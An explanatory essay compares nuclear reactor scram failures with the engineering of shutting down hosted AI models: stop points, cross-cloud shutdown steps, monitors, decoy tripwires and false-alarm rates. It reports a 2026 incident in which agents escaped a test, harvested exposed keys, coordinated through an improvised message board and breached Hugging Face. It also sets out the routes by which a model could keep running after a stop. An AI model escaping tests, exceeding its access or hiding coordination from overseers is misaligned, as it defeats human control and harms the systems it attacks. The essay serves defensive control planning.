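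Investigators never established why the water had collected. An obstruction in a drain or vent line was the most likely reason, but the pressure of the scram may have cleared it, or inspectors may have removed it without noticing.

Coolant flow, temperature and pressure stayed normal, and the event did no damage. Lochbaum, in *Fission Stories #107*, a column for the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that the result might have been different if the reactor had needed to stop within seconds. He also notes that the government's Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s had put the chance of blocked discharge piping interfering with a shutdown at less than one in 10 million. The event is much easier to explain if that estimate was far too low, although one event cannot prove the estimate wrong.

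Experts had already disagreed widely about the overall risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* recounts that estimates in the 1970s ranged from one failure in a thousand reactor-years to considerably less than one in a million. Scarce data explains part of that gap, but the estimates also depend on how much weight an analyst gives to shared causes of failure that nobody has identified yet.

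The NRC told owners of similar reactors to check the pipes for water within three days and to run test scrams within 20. Owners also had to train operators to handle a partial scram, for which Browns Ferry had no emergency procedure. The permanent remedy was to connect the discharge pipes more directly to the tank, so that the switches would respond before the pipes filled. NRC's *Issue 41* adds that the agency recommended more water sensors, of different types, because floats had proved unreliable.

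Inspections after the event found unrelated faults in the scram systems of other plants. At Hatch Unit 2 in Georgia, two of the four level switches had collapsed floats. Both Peach Bottom reactors had incorrect parts in their backup scram valves, so the valves could not have worked. Lanik's office also found that a partial loss of air pressure could let the scram valves leak enough water to fill the pipes without moving any rods. The original design was fail-safe against a complete loss of air, but a slow loss could have disabled the scram before triggering it. The NRC then required equipment that would scram the reactor automatically when the air pressure fell.

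### Salem, 1983: two breakers with the same worn part

In February 1983, both trip breakers at Salem Unit 1, a Westinghouse reactor, stuck together on two occasions within four days. Either breaker could have dropped all the rods by itself. If each breaker stuck independently once in a hundred trips, both would stick together once in ten thousand trips.

On February 25, low water in a steam generator produced a valid trip signal, but neither breaker opened. An operator tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later. At the time, automatic signals went only to the undervoltage devices, which open the breakers when current stops. The manual switch worked because it also powered the shunt trips.

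The automatic scram had failed in the same way on February 22. Operators had also tripped the reactor by hand that day, so the rods went in and the plant's review focused on why they had tripped it. According to *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), the utility recognized the first failure only on February 26, when questions from the NRC led it to reexamine the computer's record of events.

There had been warnings when one breaker at the neighboring Unit 2 failed in a test in August 1982 and one failed during a real trip on January 6, 1983. Each time the second breaker was enough, so the problem looked like an isolated fault. After the January failure, workers cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the undervoltage devices on all the Unit 1 breakers, with a Westinghouse representative supervising. Both Unit 1 breakers worked on February 20 but failed on February 22.

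NRC staff concluded that the main cause was excessive wear, made worse by lack of lubrication and poor maintenance. Salem had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them and had no specific procedure for it. The January work orders listed the breakers as unrelated to safety, so the work received no quality review. Westinghouse examined one device and found no fault in its design or manufacture. The NRC's consultant, Franklin Research Center, noticed rough latch surfaces that the factory seemed not to have smoothed, although Westinghouse had added that step in 1973. Nobody could fully establish the cause, because workers had oiled the devices after the event and the failure could not be reproduced.

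According to NRC's *Issue 75*, the agency then required Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox reactors to send automatic trip signals to the shunt trips as well. Plants also had to classify every part needed for a trip as safety equipment, test the trip devices separately, and analyze each unplanned shutdown before restarting.

The NRC task force blamed poor maintenance and poor management, but its main proposal was to add a different kind of scram system, which a badly run plant could neglect along with the existing one. According to the NRC record of a meeting about the task force's report, W. Kerr asked how the proposal addressed the problem.

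Kerr's objection is a good one, but different equipment still helps because neglect is less likely to disable two unlike mechanisms at once. An unlubricated latch can stop an undervoltage device from working while the shunt trip can still force the breaker open. The later Westinghouse data are consistent with this. From 1984 to 1995, Eide and colleagues counted two failures of undervoltage coils in 9,856 demands and eight of shunt trips in 13,048, but no case in 13,546 in which the breaker's mechanism defeated both. Breaker failures fell to about 7 percent of the system's total failure probability. Eide and colleagues credit both the automatic shunt trip and better maintenance, but their data can't separate the two effects.

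### Chernobyl, 1986: rods that added to the reaction

The rods at Browns Ferry and Salem would have stopped the reactors if they had gone in, but at Chernobyl Unit 4, in Soviet Ukraine, inserting the rods probably helped destroy the reactor. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how the design made this possible.

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to carry off the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, but it absorbed fewer as steam, so more steam could mean more power, which made more steam. In American boiling water reactors, extra steam weakens the reaction because the water itself slows the neutrons.

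Most control rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction in the lower core increased before the absorber could reach it. Full insertion took 18 seconds, compared with two to four in a typical pressurized water reactor.

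On April 26, 1986, the staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could supply power during an electrical failure. They had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. The core was seven meters tall, and its upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors, so absorbers entering at the top did little to slow the reaction at the bottom. Four of the eight cooling pumps slowed with the turbine, so less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled. A scram began just before the power surged.

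The IAEA group does not claim to know what started the surge. The extra steam probably contributed, and a pump problem or a broken fuel channel could have led to much the same accident. The group calls the rods' effect "probably a decisive contributory factor". Its 1986 report, based on the Soviet account, put most of the blame on the operators and said that one of the automatic trips they had blocked would have saved the reactor. The group withdrew that statement in its 1992 report because the trip might instead have destroyed the reactor a little earlier.

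Voting logic does not protect against this kind of failure, which could have happened even if every sensor was right and every rod moved as designed. All the rods with this graphite section had the same flaw, so redundancy made the effect larger.

The danger was greatest when the rods started from the top. A rule required a minimum number of rods to stay effectively in the core, but operators thought of it mainly as a way to keep the power even. The computer that calculated how many rods were effectively in the core was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a value. The protection system did not use that value.

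Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the effect of the rods in 1983. The chief designer told other RBMK plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them, apparently because people thought the conditions for it would never arise. After the accident, Soviet plants cut the insertion time to 12 seconds and installed rods that left no column of water beneath them. They also added 24 fast-acting rods designed to have a large effect within 2.5 seconds, and changed the fuel and fixed absorbers so that steam increased the reaction less.

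### Backup shutdown by different equipment

In response to failed scrams, the US NRC adopted a rule in 1984 requiring a backup that doesn't depend on the same parts. The rule, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, applies to all commercial pressurized and boiling water reactors except those that have permanently shut down.

Every pressurized water reactor must have separate equipment that starts the emergency feedwater pumps and trips the turbine if a scram fails. This equipment keeps removing heat but does not insert the control rods. Meanwhile, the reaction weakens because the water gets hotter and less dense, so it slows neutrons less well. Reactors built by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, different system for cutting power to the rods.

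Boiling water reactors need a second set of valves that can release the air and start the rods moving. They must also stop their recirculation pumps automatically, which lets more steam collect in the core and lowers the power within seconds. If the rods don't go in, operators can pump in water containing boron. This is slower than a scram, but it does not use the rods, their pistons or the discharge pipes. After Browns Ferry, the NRC told operators to start injecting boron if 30 rods, or five adjacent ones, stayed out and the reactor's water level or the temperature of its cooling pool could not be kept within limits.

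The rule requires the backup to differ from the main system only in the equipment after the sensor's output, so the two systems may share sensors. A fault that makes every pressure sensor read low could therefore disable both. The NRC evidently accepted that risk. A plant also has other kinds of sensor that would respond to most accidents. Raughley and Lanik, who evaluated the rule for the NRC, concluded that it had reduced the risk from failed scrams.

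#### The policy for computers

Digital protection systems create a new way for every channel to fail at once, because a signal that triggers a programming mistake in one channel will trigger it in all four. According to a later NRC presentation, the NRC's 1993 policy requires applicants to assess whether their design has enough diversity and to analyze each possible common failure for every accident in the safety analysis. Where such a failure could disable a safety function, the usual solution was a backup that did not use the same software.

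That policy is now more flexible. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation*, asked the agency's commissioners to let applicants use risk calculations to show how much protection they need. In some cases, applicants might then need no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved the change, with edits, in NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023), and the staff revised their review instructions in NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024).

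It is reasonable to argue against requiring a backup where a failure would do little harm. A backup costs money, needs maintenance and can cause spurious trips of its own, so it may not make a plant safer. But the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate, because engineers can count how often relays stick but have no comparable record of a hidden programming error until it appears. The argument is therefore stronger when it rests mainly on how little harm the failure could do than on how unlikely it is.

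### Identical software replicas

Companies that run online services use replicas, identical copies of a program on several servers, so that one broken machine doesn't stop the service. Suppose an AI company runs four replicas of the program that checks for a shutdown order, and any two of them can stop the model. If the replicas fail only because of random hardware faults, the probabilities in the table apply. If half of the failures come from the code they share, the system's failure probability is about 0.005, so running four replicas only halves the 0.01 probability for a single one. If all of the failures come from shared code, the probability stays at 0.01.

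Besides code, replicas may share a configuration file, a security certificate or a status service that they check before continuing. If four replicas receive the same wrong answer, they will agree, as the four float switches at Browns Ferry would have done. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Updates are another source of shared faults, much as the January maintenance was at Salem. A company can reduce this risk by updating one replica at a time and checking that it can still stop the model before updating the next. This protects against new mistakes but not against old ones that every version contains. Shared faults can also stop a healthy service, and voting will not filter out a false shutdown order that every replica accepts.

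A backup built on a different principle improves reliability more than another replica does. If the main system fails with probability 0.0005, as in the beta-factor example, and a separate backup fails one time in a hundred for unrelated reasons, both fail together with probability 0.000005. That is close to what four independent channels would achieve. Even a mediocre backup is valuable if it is different enough to fail for unrelated reasons. Using separate programming teams doesn't guarantee this difference, since two teams working from the same mistaken specification can make the same error.

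An automatic backup that can stop the service by itself adds false trips of its own. If it trips falsely with probability 0.01, the combined chance of a false trip rises from about 0.001 to 0.011. A manual backup avoids most of these false trips, but it is slower and depends on somebody noticing that the automatic system has failed, which took 25 seconds at Salem.

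## Where a hosted AI service can be stopped

In a Westinghouse reactor, all trip signals go to the same two breakers on one power line. A hosted AI service has no such common point; engineers can intervene at many points between a user's request and a building's electricity supply, and these belong to different companies.

In the explainer *AI Kill Switches*, published in November 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, Feldgoise and colleagues use level, owner and action to classify the points where a hosted AI service can be stopped. The intervention level is the layer of technology where the stop happens, from chips and buildings up to software and network connections. The intervention owner is whoever has technical control at that level and can carry out the order, which may not be the model's developer. The intervention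 action is what the owner does, and it can be narrow or broad. At the network level, for example, an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many.

The right stop depends on the incident. Blocking an account or an address may be enough against a criminal who uses a commercial model in the ordinary way. An agent that has escaped from a test without its operator noticing may require several broader stops, coordinated among several owners. Responders have to work out where the incident originates, which stop would end it with the least disruption, and how to reach the owner of that stop. Feldgoise and colleagues pose these as questions for whoever issues a shutdown order, but a company can answer many of them before an incident occurs.

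### From one request to the power supply

The table lists eight points where a hosted AI service can be stopped, ordered roughly from narrowest to broadest. The times are engineering estimates, measured from when someone with access gives the command.

| Point | Who controls it | Time to act | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request or session | Operator of the gateway and servers | Under a second to a few seconds | Nothing |
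| One account or key | Operator of the gateway's accounts | Seconds to minutes | All other work under that account |
| One tool or credential | The customer, or the company that runs the tool | Seconds to an hour or more | Other programs that use the same credential |
| One model at the gateway | Operator of each gateway | Seconds to minutes | Every legitimate use of the model through that gateway |
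| Inference servers | Developer or cloud company | Seconds to several minutes | Other models on the same servers |
| Decryption key for the weights | Whoever manages the key | When a copy next tries to start | Other models under the same key |
| Network of a site | Data-center operator or telecom carrier | Seconds to minutes | Everything the site serves |
| Power of a site | Data-center operator, or the utility for the grid connection | At once inside the building, much later from the grid | Everything in the building |

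A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a server usually processes many users' requests together. To stop one request, the serving software drops it from the group after the current token and frees its memory, without interrupting the others. However, the customer's program may treat the interruption as a network fault and send the same request again. Ending a session permanently therefore also requires the gateway to refuse its next request.

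Customers identify themselves with an API key, a secret string that their program sends with each request. The operator can disable the key so that the gateway rejects those requests. Gateways often store the results of recent key checks to save time, so a disabled key can keep working until the stored result expires. A determined user can also come back with a second account or a stolen key. Some companies run all their work through one key, so disabling it to stop one bad agent also stops the harmless ones.

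Revoking an agent's credentials leaves the model able to produce output, but the mail server, database or bank no longer accepts instructions from the agent's program. The owners of those systems can do this without the model's developer. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* gives the example of a financial agent that routes transactions improperly. The switch disables the agent and blocks its access to other systems until staff have restored the last working configuration. How quickly revocation takes effect depends on the credential. Some systems check it with a central service every time it is used, while others issue signed passes that stay valid until they expire, often an hour later. Revocation also misses any credential that nobody remembers granting. Axios reported that Salesforce's MuleSoft claims its Agent Kill Switch can halt anything from one request to a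 whole company account, block the agent's credentials, and keep working even if the agent tries to evade it.

Blocking a model at the gateway is the narrowest way to stop it for all of the gateway's customers. The gateway keeps a list of model names and the servers that run each model. When engineers block an entry, requests for that model fail while other models keep answering. The servers still hold the weights, however, so anything that reaches them by another path, such as a developer's internal tools, still gets replies. A gateway may also offer the same model under a dated name, under a label like "latest" and in customized versions, so blocking one name may leave the others working. Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to the AWS documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, that model answers on two separate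 Bedrock endpoints, or network addresses, so blocking only one would leave the model available through the other.

Engineers stop the inference servers by using the control plane to end the program that holds the weights. This clears the program's memory, and any unfinished replies are lost. By default, Kubernetes gives a program 30 seconds to finish before killing it, but a company may have set a longer period so that users don't lose long answers. Large models usually run across several chips that constantly exchange data, so cutting the links between the chips would also stop the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists kill switches in the chips and limits on these links among the controls that could operate at a data center. All of these measures leave the stored files intact, so the model can start again elsewhere.

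If a developer encrypts the stored weights, a server needs the decryption key to load them. Withdrawing the key stops new copies from starting, including the replacements that a cluster manager launches. It normally does nothing to a copy that is already running, because the server decrypted the weights when it started. Used alone, this method is very slow, because the service shrinks only as servers crash or restart. The key's owner may be neither the developer nor the cloud company. For example, AWS lets a customer encrypt a customized model with the customer's own key, which Bedrock can use only under a permission called a grant. Withdrawing a key does not affect unencrypted copies, including any that a thief has made. Destroying the key would make the encrypted files useless, so a company that may want the model back has to keep a copy of the key somewhere safe.

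Cutting a site's network keeps the model's replies from getting out but leaves the model running. A job whose data and tools are all inside the building can continue unobserved. Engineers also lose their usual remote connection, so they need an out-of-band link or somebody on site to reach the machines. The software that distributes traffic may treat the site as failed and send its users to another site running the same model.

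Opening the breakers between the batteries and the servers stops every chip at once. Cutting only the grid connection may leave the chips on. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events of this kind. When the power returns, the servers may start up and load the same model again, so even cutting all power does not guarantee that the model stays off.

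All these measures require someone to know where the model is running. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall that existing security tools could contain a system whose location is known, but that doing so on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do".

### Refusing requests, ending work and preventing a restart

Dropping the control rods stops a reactor and keeps it stopped. For an AI model, refusing new requests, ending the work in progress and preventing a restart are separate operations. Engineers can easily complete one and believe they have done all three.

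A long reply can continue after the gateway closes. Fable 5 can write up to 128,000 tokens in one reply, according to AWS. At 50 tokens per second, an assumed but plausible speed, a reply that starts just before the gateway closes could continue for about 43 minutes. During that time, the gateway would refuse every new request, so a test from outside would suggest that the model was off.

Batch jobs can last longer still. A customer submits thousands of requests at once and collects the results hours later. The requests pass the gateway on submission, then wait in a queue that the servers may read directly. Engineers have to empty the queue as well as close the gateway. If they only pause the queue, the old jobs will run as soon as the model comes back.

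Agents are easier to interrupt in one respect, because an agent's program sends a new request for each step and the service can refuse the next one. But AWS says Fable 5 can work on its own on tasks that take several days and delegate parts of them to other agents, called sub-agents. If the sub-agents have their own sessions, they may keep working after the main agent's session ends. A customer's program may also respond to a refusal by switching to another company's model, so that the agent continues the same task with the same credentials even though the first model has stopped.

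Some of what an agent starts can continue without a model. AWS says that Claude Platform on AWS, a second way to buy Anthropic's models through Amazon, includes a feature for executing code. A program a model has written and launched can keep running after the model stops, so the operator has to end it separately. An agent may also have sent a payment to a bank or set up a daily task on a rented server. Another company now controls each of these, and the developer can't recall them. The customer has to contact the bank or the server company, which is possible only if someone kept a record of what the agent did.

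To prevent a restart, engineers mostly need to change instructions they wrote for ordinary failures. Besides the cluster manager, many companies use deployment tools that compare the running system with a stored description and automatically correct any difference. If engineers remove a model without changing the stored description, the tool may restore the model a few minutes later.

### Why every copy has to stop

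A large service runs in several regions, each a group of data centers in one area, and someone who orders a stop has to remember all of them. At its launch in June 2026, Fable 5 was available on Bedrock in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, and on Claude Platform on AWS in North America, South America, Europe and Asia Pacific, according to Channy (2026) on the AWS News Blog. In September, AWS (2026) announced that it was also offering the successor, Fable 5.1, in GovCloud, its separate regions for US government work.

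Customers' safeguards against outages also make a model harder to stop. According to Anthropic's documentation, customers can run work on more than one platform and fail over between them, meaning their software switches when one platform stops responding. In an emergency, this software can't distinguish a deliberate stop on one platform from an outage, so it moves the work to a platform where the model still runs.

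The voting arithmetic for reactor channels therefore works in reverse. A two-out-of-four system trips even if two channels fail, but a model is off only if the stop succeeds on every route by which customers can reach it. If each of *n* routes independently has a probability *p* of failing to stop, then:

chance that the model is still running somewhere = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With six routes and *p* at 0.01, the chance that at least one route stays open is almost 6 percent. A second, independent measure on each route, such as ending the server programs as well as closing the gateway, would lower *p* to 0.0001 and that chance to about 0.06 percent. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because engineers would use the same list of routes for both measures. A route missing from the list would be covered by neither, which is a common-cause failure.

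### Stopping one model across three partner clouds

Suppose a provider sells two models, A and B, through its own interface and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, under arrangements like those Anthropic had in mid-2026. It has to stop A everywhere and keep B running. The three clouds account for five routes, because Amazon and Microsoft each offer two:

| Route | Who runs the model |
|---|---|
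| The provider's own interface | The provider |
| Claude Platform on AWS | The provider, with AWS checking customers' identity |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS |
| Google Vertex AI | Google, on its own infrastructure |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure | The provider, on Microsoft's cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry, hosted by the provider | The provider |

The provider can stop A by itself on four of the six routes, but on Bedrock it has to ask AWS. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS deploys each provider's models in a dedicated account that the providers can't access. So when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, it asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *BRIEF-AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. The provider would presumably have to ask Google as well.

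A list of the places where a hosted model runs goes out of date quickly. Felix (2026), a volunteer moderator on a Microsoft forum, explained in April that Claude models in Foundry ran on infrastructure hosted by Anthropic, while those in Bedrock and Vertex AI ran on the cloud companies' own. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes a version on Azure that Anthropic has added since then and also operates, so a shutdown plan written in April would have left it out.

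The provider would need to do roughly the following:

1. Send AWS and Google an order that gives every name of model A. Ask them to refuse it at all endpoints in all regions, end its running and queued work, remove it from their servers, and report the time of each step.
2. Set the gateways on the other four routes to refuse A under every name.
3. Set the required number of copies of A to zero in each cluster manager, and make the same change in the stored settings that the deployment tools use.
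4. Clear A's batch queues, close its open sessions, and end any programs that its agents have started on the provider's machines.
5. End every server program that still holds A's weights.
6. Withdraw the servers' access to A's decryption key, and keep a copy of the key offline.
7. Tell customers what has stopped, so that they can turn off automatic switching and check what their agents left unfinished.

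The order to the partners goes first because it will probably take longest. Engineers have to change the number of copies before they end the server programs, or the cluster manager will start replacements. If A and B share machines, the engineers must end A's program without shutting down the machines. The two models also need separate keys, since withdrawing a shared key would prevent B from restarting after an ordinary crash.

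B also needs enough capacity for the customers who switch to it. If the two models carried equal loads and all of A's customers moved, B's load would double. The provider could run B on the machines that A had been using, but loading B onto them takes time, and the provider may have to limit each customer's usage in the meantime.

Products that contain the model also need to be checked. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) lists GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, among the products that lost Fable 5 in June. Closing one of the six routes is enough to cut off a product that gets the model through it, but a product with its own copy of the model or its own connection to the servers is a seventh route.

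#### Confirming that the model is off

The simplest check is to request A from ordinary customer accounts on every route, at every endpoint, in every region and under every name. Testers should get a refusal each time, while requests for B should succeed. For a model in two Bedrock regions with two endpoints each, that means four tests per name on Bedrock alone. Classmethod, a Japanese technology company, ran similar checks for the opposite purpose after service returned on July 1. Its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) tested the model on different interfaces and looked for changes in its regions. Classmethod also tried a "global profile", which can send a request to any of several regions. One refusal through such a profile therefore shows little about the other regions.

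These tests do not detect a long reply or a batch job that is still running. To find these, the server operators have to count the programs that hold A's weights and the tokens A produces each minute. Both numbers should fall to zero and stay there for longer than a replacement copy takes to start.

A search of the logs can find what the tests missed, such as a successful request to A after the cutoff time. AWS describes a similar search in a guide for organizations that want to restrict models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Administrators search their combined logs for newly created models with "deepseek" in a label or a storage address. This takes little effort, but it would miss a renamed copy.

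The provider can count and search on the routes it runs. On Bedrock, AWS stores any retained inputs and outputs and does not share them with the companies that make the models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. If a customer lets requests cross regions, the records are in the region that processed them, so AWS would have to search every region. The provider has to rely on AWS's report, supported by tests the provider runs from outside.

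Those tests should cover all regions even after a partner reports success, because a cloud setting can apply to fewer regions than it appears to. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that applies only in the region where a customer makes it. That setting concerns stored data, not access to models, but if a rule for blocking a model worked the same way, an engineer could block the model in Virginia, confirm that test requests fail there, and leave it available in Stockholm.

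The provider should record for each route when new requests stopped, when the last work ended and when a restart became impossible. The slowest route determines how long the whole stop takes. If the provider closes its own gateways in one minute and a partner needs two hours, customers whose software switches routes automatically could have used A for those two hours.

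## What should trigger a shutdown

A reactor trips when a physical quantity such as pressure crosses a setpoint that engineers have calculated from a known limit. Too much pressure would burst the pipes, so the instrument measures the danger directly. An AI service produces many exact measurements, such as requests per second, but none of them measures danger directly. A model that helps a thief break into a bank may use no more time or computing power than one that helps the bank test its defenses.

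The harm a hosted AI model causes depends on what its output does outside the service, and the operator usually sees only indirect signs of it. Operators can't calculate a shutdown setpoint the way reactor designers can from the strength of a pressure vessel. They have to judge each possible signal by how often it appears when something is wrong and how often it appears when nothing is.

### The candidate signals

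Traffic and spending limits are the closest equivalent to a reactor's setpoints. A gateway can count an account's requests and charges exactly and cut it off at a fixed limit, but the limit is arbitrary because nobody knows how many requests make an agent dangerous. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face analyzed the July break-in and found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. That is about five a minute, which would not stand out in a large service's traffic.

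Limits work better on a small system with a well-known normal load. On July 4, a week before the break-in, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Engineers who investigated the outage found that someone had gained administrator access to the server.

Security alarms come from tools that monitor networks and accounts for signs of intrusion, such as a program probing one machine after another. The tools detect real events, but a person usually has to interpret them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an alarm on June 27 that led staff to agents misusing the package server. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The tools also cover only the systems their owner can observe, so if a customer's agent attacks another company, the alarms may go off only at that company.

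A decoy credential is a fake password or key that no legitimate program has a reason to use. Any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. Apart from authorized security tests, few harmless sessions would trigger one, so a single alarm is strong evidence of a harmful session. But a decoy can't detect an agent that never finds it. The agents in the July incident collected exposed keys and tried them, so well-placed decoys might have revealed them early. OpenAI has since been adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires", a term that would cover such decoys.

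Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, as they work. A reasoning monitor is a second model that reads this text together with the first model's actions and looks for signs of problems such as deception or an attempt to get around a security control. It could in principle detect a plan before the first model carries it out. The OpenAI monitor that SecurityBrief New Zealand describes checked sessions only after the actions were taken, though faster checks might eventually run beforehand. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

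People can notice problems that nobody has built a detector for, but their reports may not reach anyone who can act on them. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and connected the break-in to its agents only on July 20.

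Victims who report from outside can also often describe the damage but not identify the session that caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that existing incident reporting relies largely on public information, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought and browser history. The operator therefore has to find the session in its own logs before it can make a narrow stop.

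Reasoning monitors may detect trouble inside a company better than employees do. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others. This comparison doesn't cover problems that both the monitor and the employees missed. Monitors do miss some dangerous behavior, according to Axios's account of Anthropic's own tests.

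### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

OpenAI had reasoning monitors before July, but they did not run on the tests from which the agents escaped. It now requires them for all training and evaluation in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report describe what should follow an alert:

1. The system notifies security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces the activity.
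2. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those who answer can end the experiment immediately.
3. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. If nobody answers the page within a short time, software terminates the evaluation. OpenAI was still building this step in August.

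OpenAI is also building a tool that finds and halts evaluations by workload, by type of agent or by evaluation task. A responder worried about one hacking test could then stop every run of it without finding each one by hand. The company says its eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". On September 2 it told two members of the US House of Representatives that its engineers were still working on automated shutdown, according to The Next Web (2026).

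The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. On June 27, the staff accepted that the alarm was true but judged that it did not require a stop. They could not have shown that it was false, because the agents really were misusing the package server. Under the new rule, the run should therefore have paused, provided that OpenAI had classed the alarm as severe. The company is still deciding which behaviors belong at each level of severity, and those decisions will affect when the rule applies.

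Terminating the evaluation when nobody answers extends the de-energize-to-trip principle to people, with an unanswered page in place of a dead wire.

These rules apply to OpenAI's internal research, where a false alarm delays an experiment. Pausing a public model whenever staff are unsure about an alert would interrupt customers who had nothing to do with the alert.

#### Would the new monitoring have worked?

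OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is plausible because the agents often described plainly in their chains of thought what they were doing. If responders had then followed the 30-minute rule, they would have had ample time to stop the tests.

But OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for. During the investigation, it improved its monitors' ability to recognize the kinds of behavior involved, which may have helped the present system. The statement also omits how many harmless runs the same system would have flagged that week. A monitor can catch almost any past incident if its designers make it sensitive enough, but staff who receive constant false alarms may start to dismiss them.

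Outside reviewers had more general doubts about using AI to interpret what other AI agents do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated part of the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators found hard to spot-check. METR did not set out to check OpenAI's claims, including the one about the earlier page.

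Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from this that reasoning monitors may not be a particularly effective defense. He prefers strict limits on what agents can access and real-time monitoring of the network. He argues that companies guard against dishonest employees this way without being able to read their minds.

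Greenblatt's experience is only indirect evidence about monitors. He and his colleagues asked AI agents to reconstruct a complicated story from more than a thousand transcripts, whereas a monitor only has to recognize that something in one session looks wrong. It can get many details wrong and still raise a justified alarm. The doubts apply more directly to the response to an alert. A responder with 30 minutes and a transcript of several million tokens will probably need an AI-written summary, and a mistaken one could lead the responder to believe that a true alert is false.

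Kahn's alternative has limits too. Access controls can prevent harm, but they don't indicate when to shut a model down. OpenAI's security tools raised an alarm in June, but the test continued. An operator has good reason to use both kinds of monitoring, particularly because they rely on different evidence.

### False alarms at scale

If a service handles 10 million sessions a day and its monitor raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000, operators will get 100 false alarms daily. Most detectors would struggle to achieve a false alarm rate that low.

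OpenAI's experience suggests that this rate is realistic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts. If there were 30 million sessions, about 3 in 100,000 set off such an alert. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the rate in ordinary use was lower.

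Most alarms will be false even if the monitor is good at catching real problems, because real problems are so rare. Suppose one session in 100 million is dangerous, and the monitor catches 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags one safe session in 100,000. At 10 million sessions a day, it will raise about one true alarm and 1,100 false ones every 11 days.

People can still review them all. At 30 minutes each, 100 alarms a day take 50 hours, a full shift for six or seven people. If they failed to clear 5 percent in time, a rule like OpenAI's would cause five pauses a day. That would be tolerable if each pause affected one session, but not if it affected the whole service.

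A rule that shut down the whole service after any single alarm would, at this rate, do so 36,500 times a year. To keep false shutdowns below one a year, the false-alarm rate per session would have to be lower than:

1 / (10,000,000 × 365) ≈ 0.00000000027

This is about 3 in 10 billion. The target of one false shutdown a year is a choice, but loosening it doesn't help much. An operator willing to accept ten a year would still need a rate below about 3 in a billion.

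It would be hard to prove that a monitor was this accurate. No real conversation set off an alert at the highest level in OpenAI's five months of monitoring, but when an event has not occurred in *N* independent trials, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence only that its true rate is below about 3/*N*. For 30 million sessions, that limit is one in 10 million, which would still allow one false shutdown a day in the example. Demonstrating a rate of 3 in 10 billion would take about 11 billion sessions without a false alarm, or three years of the service's entire traffic. A major update to the model or the monitor could make the earlier results irrelevant.

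### Narrow stops and wide stops

It makes sense for a single alarm to stop only the session it concerns, because 100 false alarms a day would then leave 99.999 percent of sessions running normally. Some tools already intervene this narrowly. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring can stall a risky action and alert a person.

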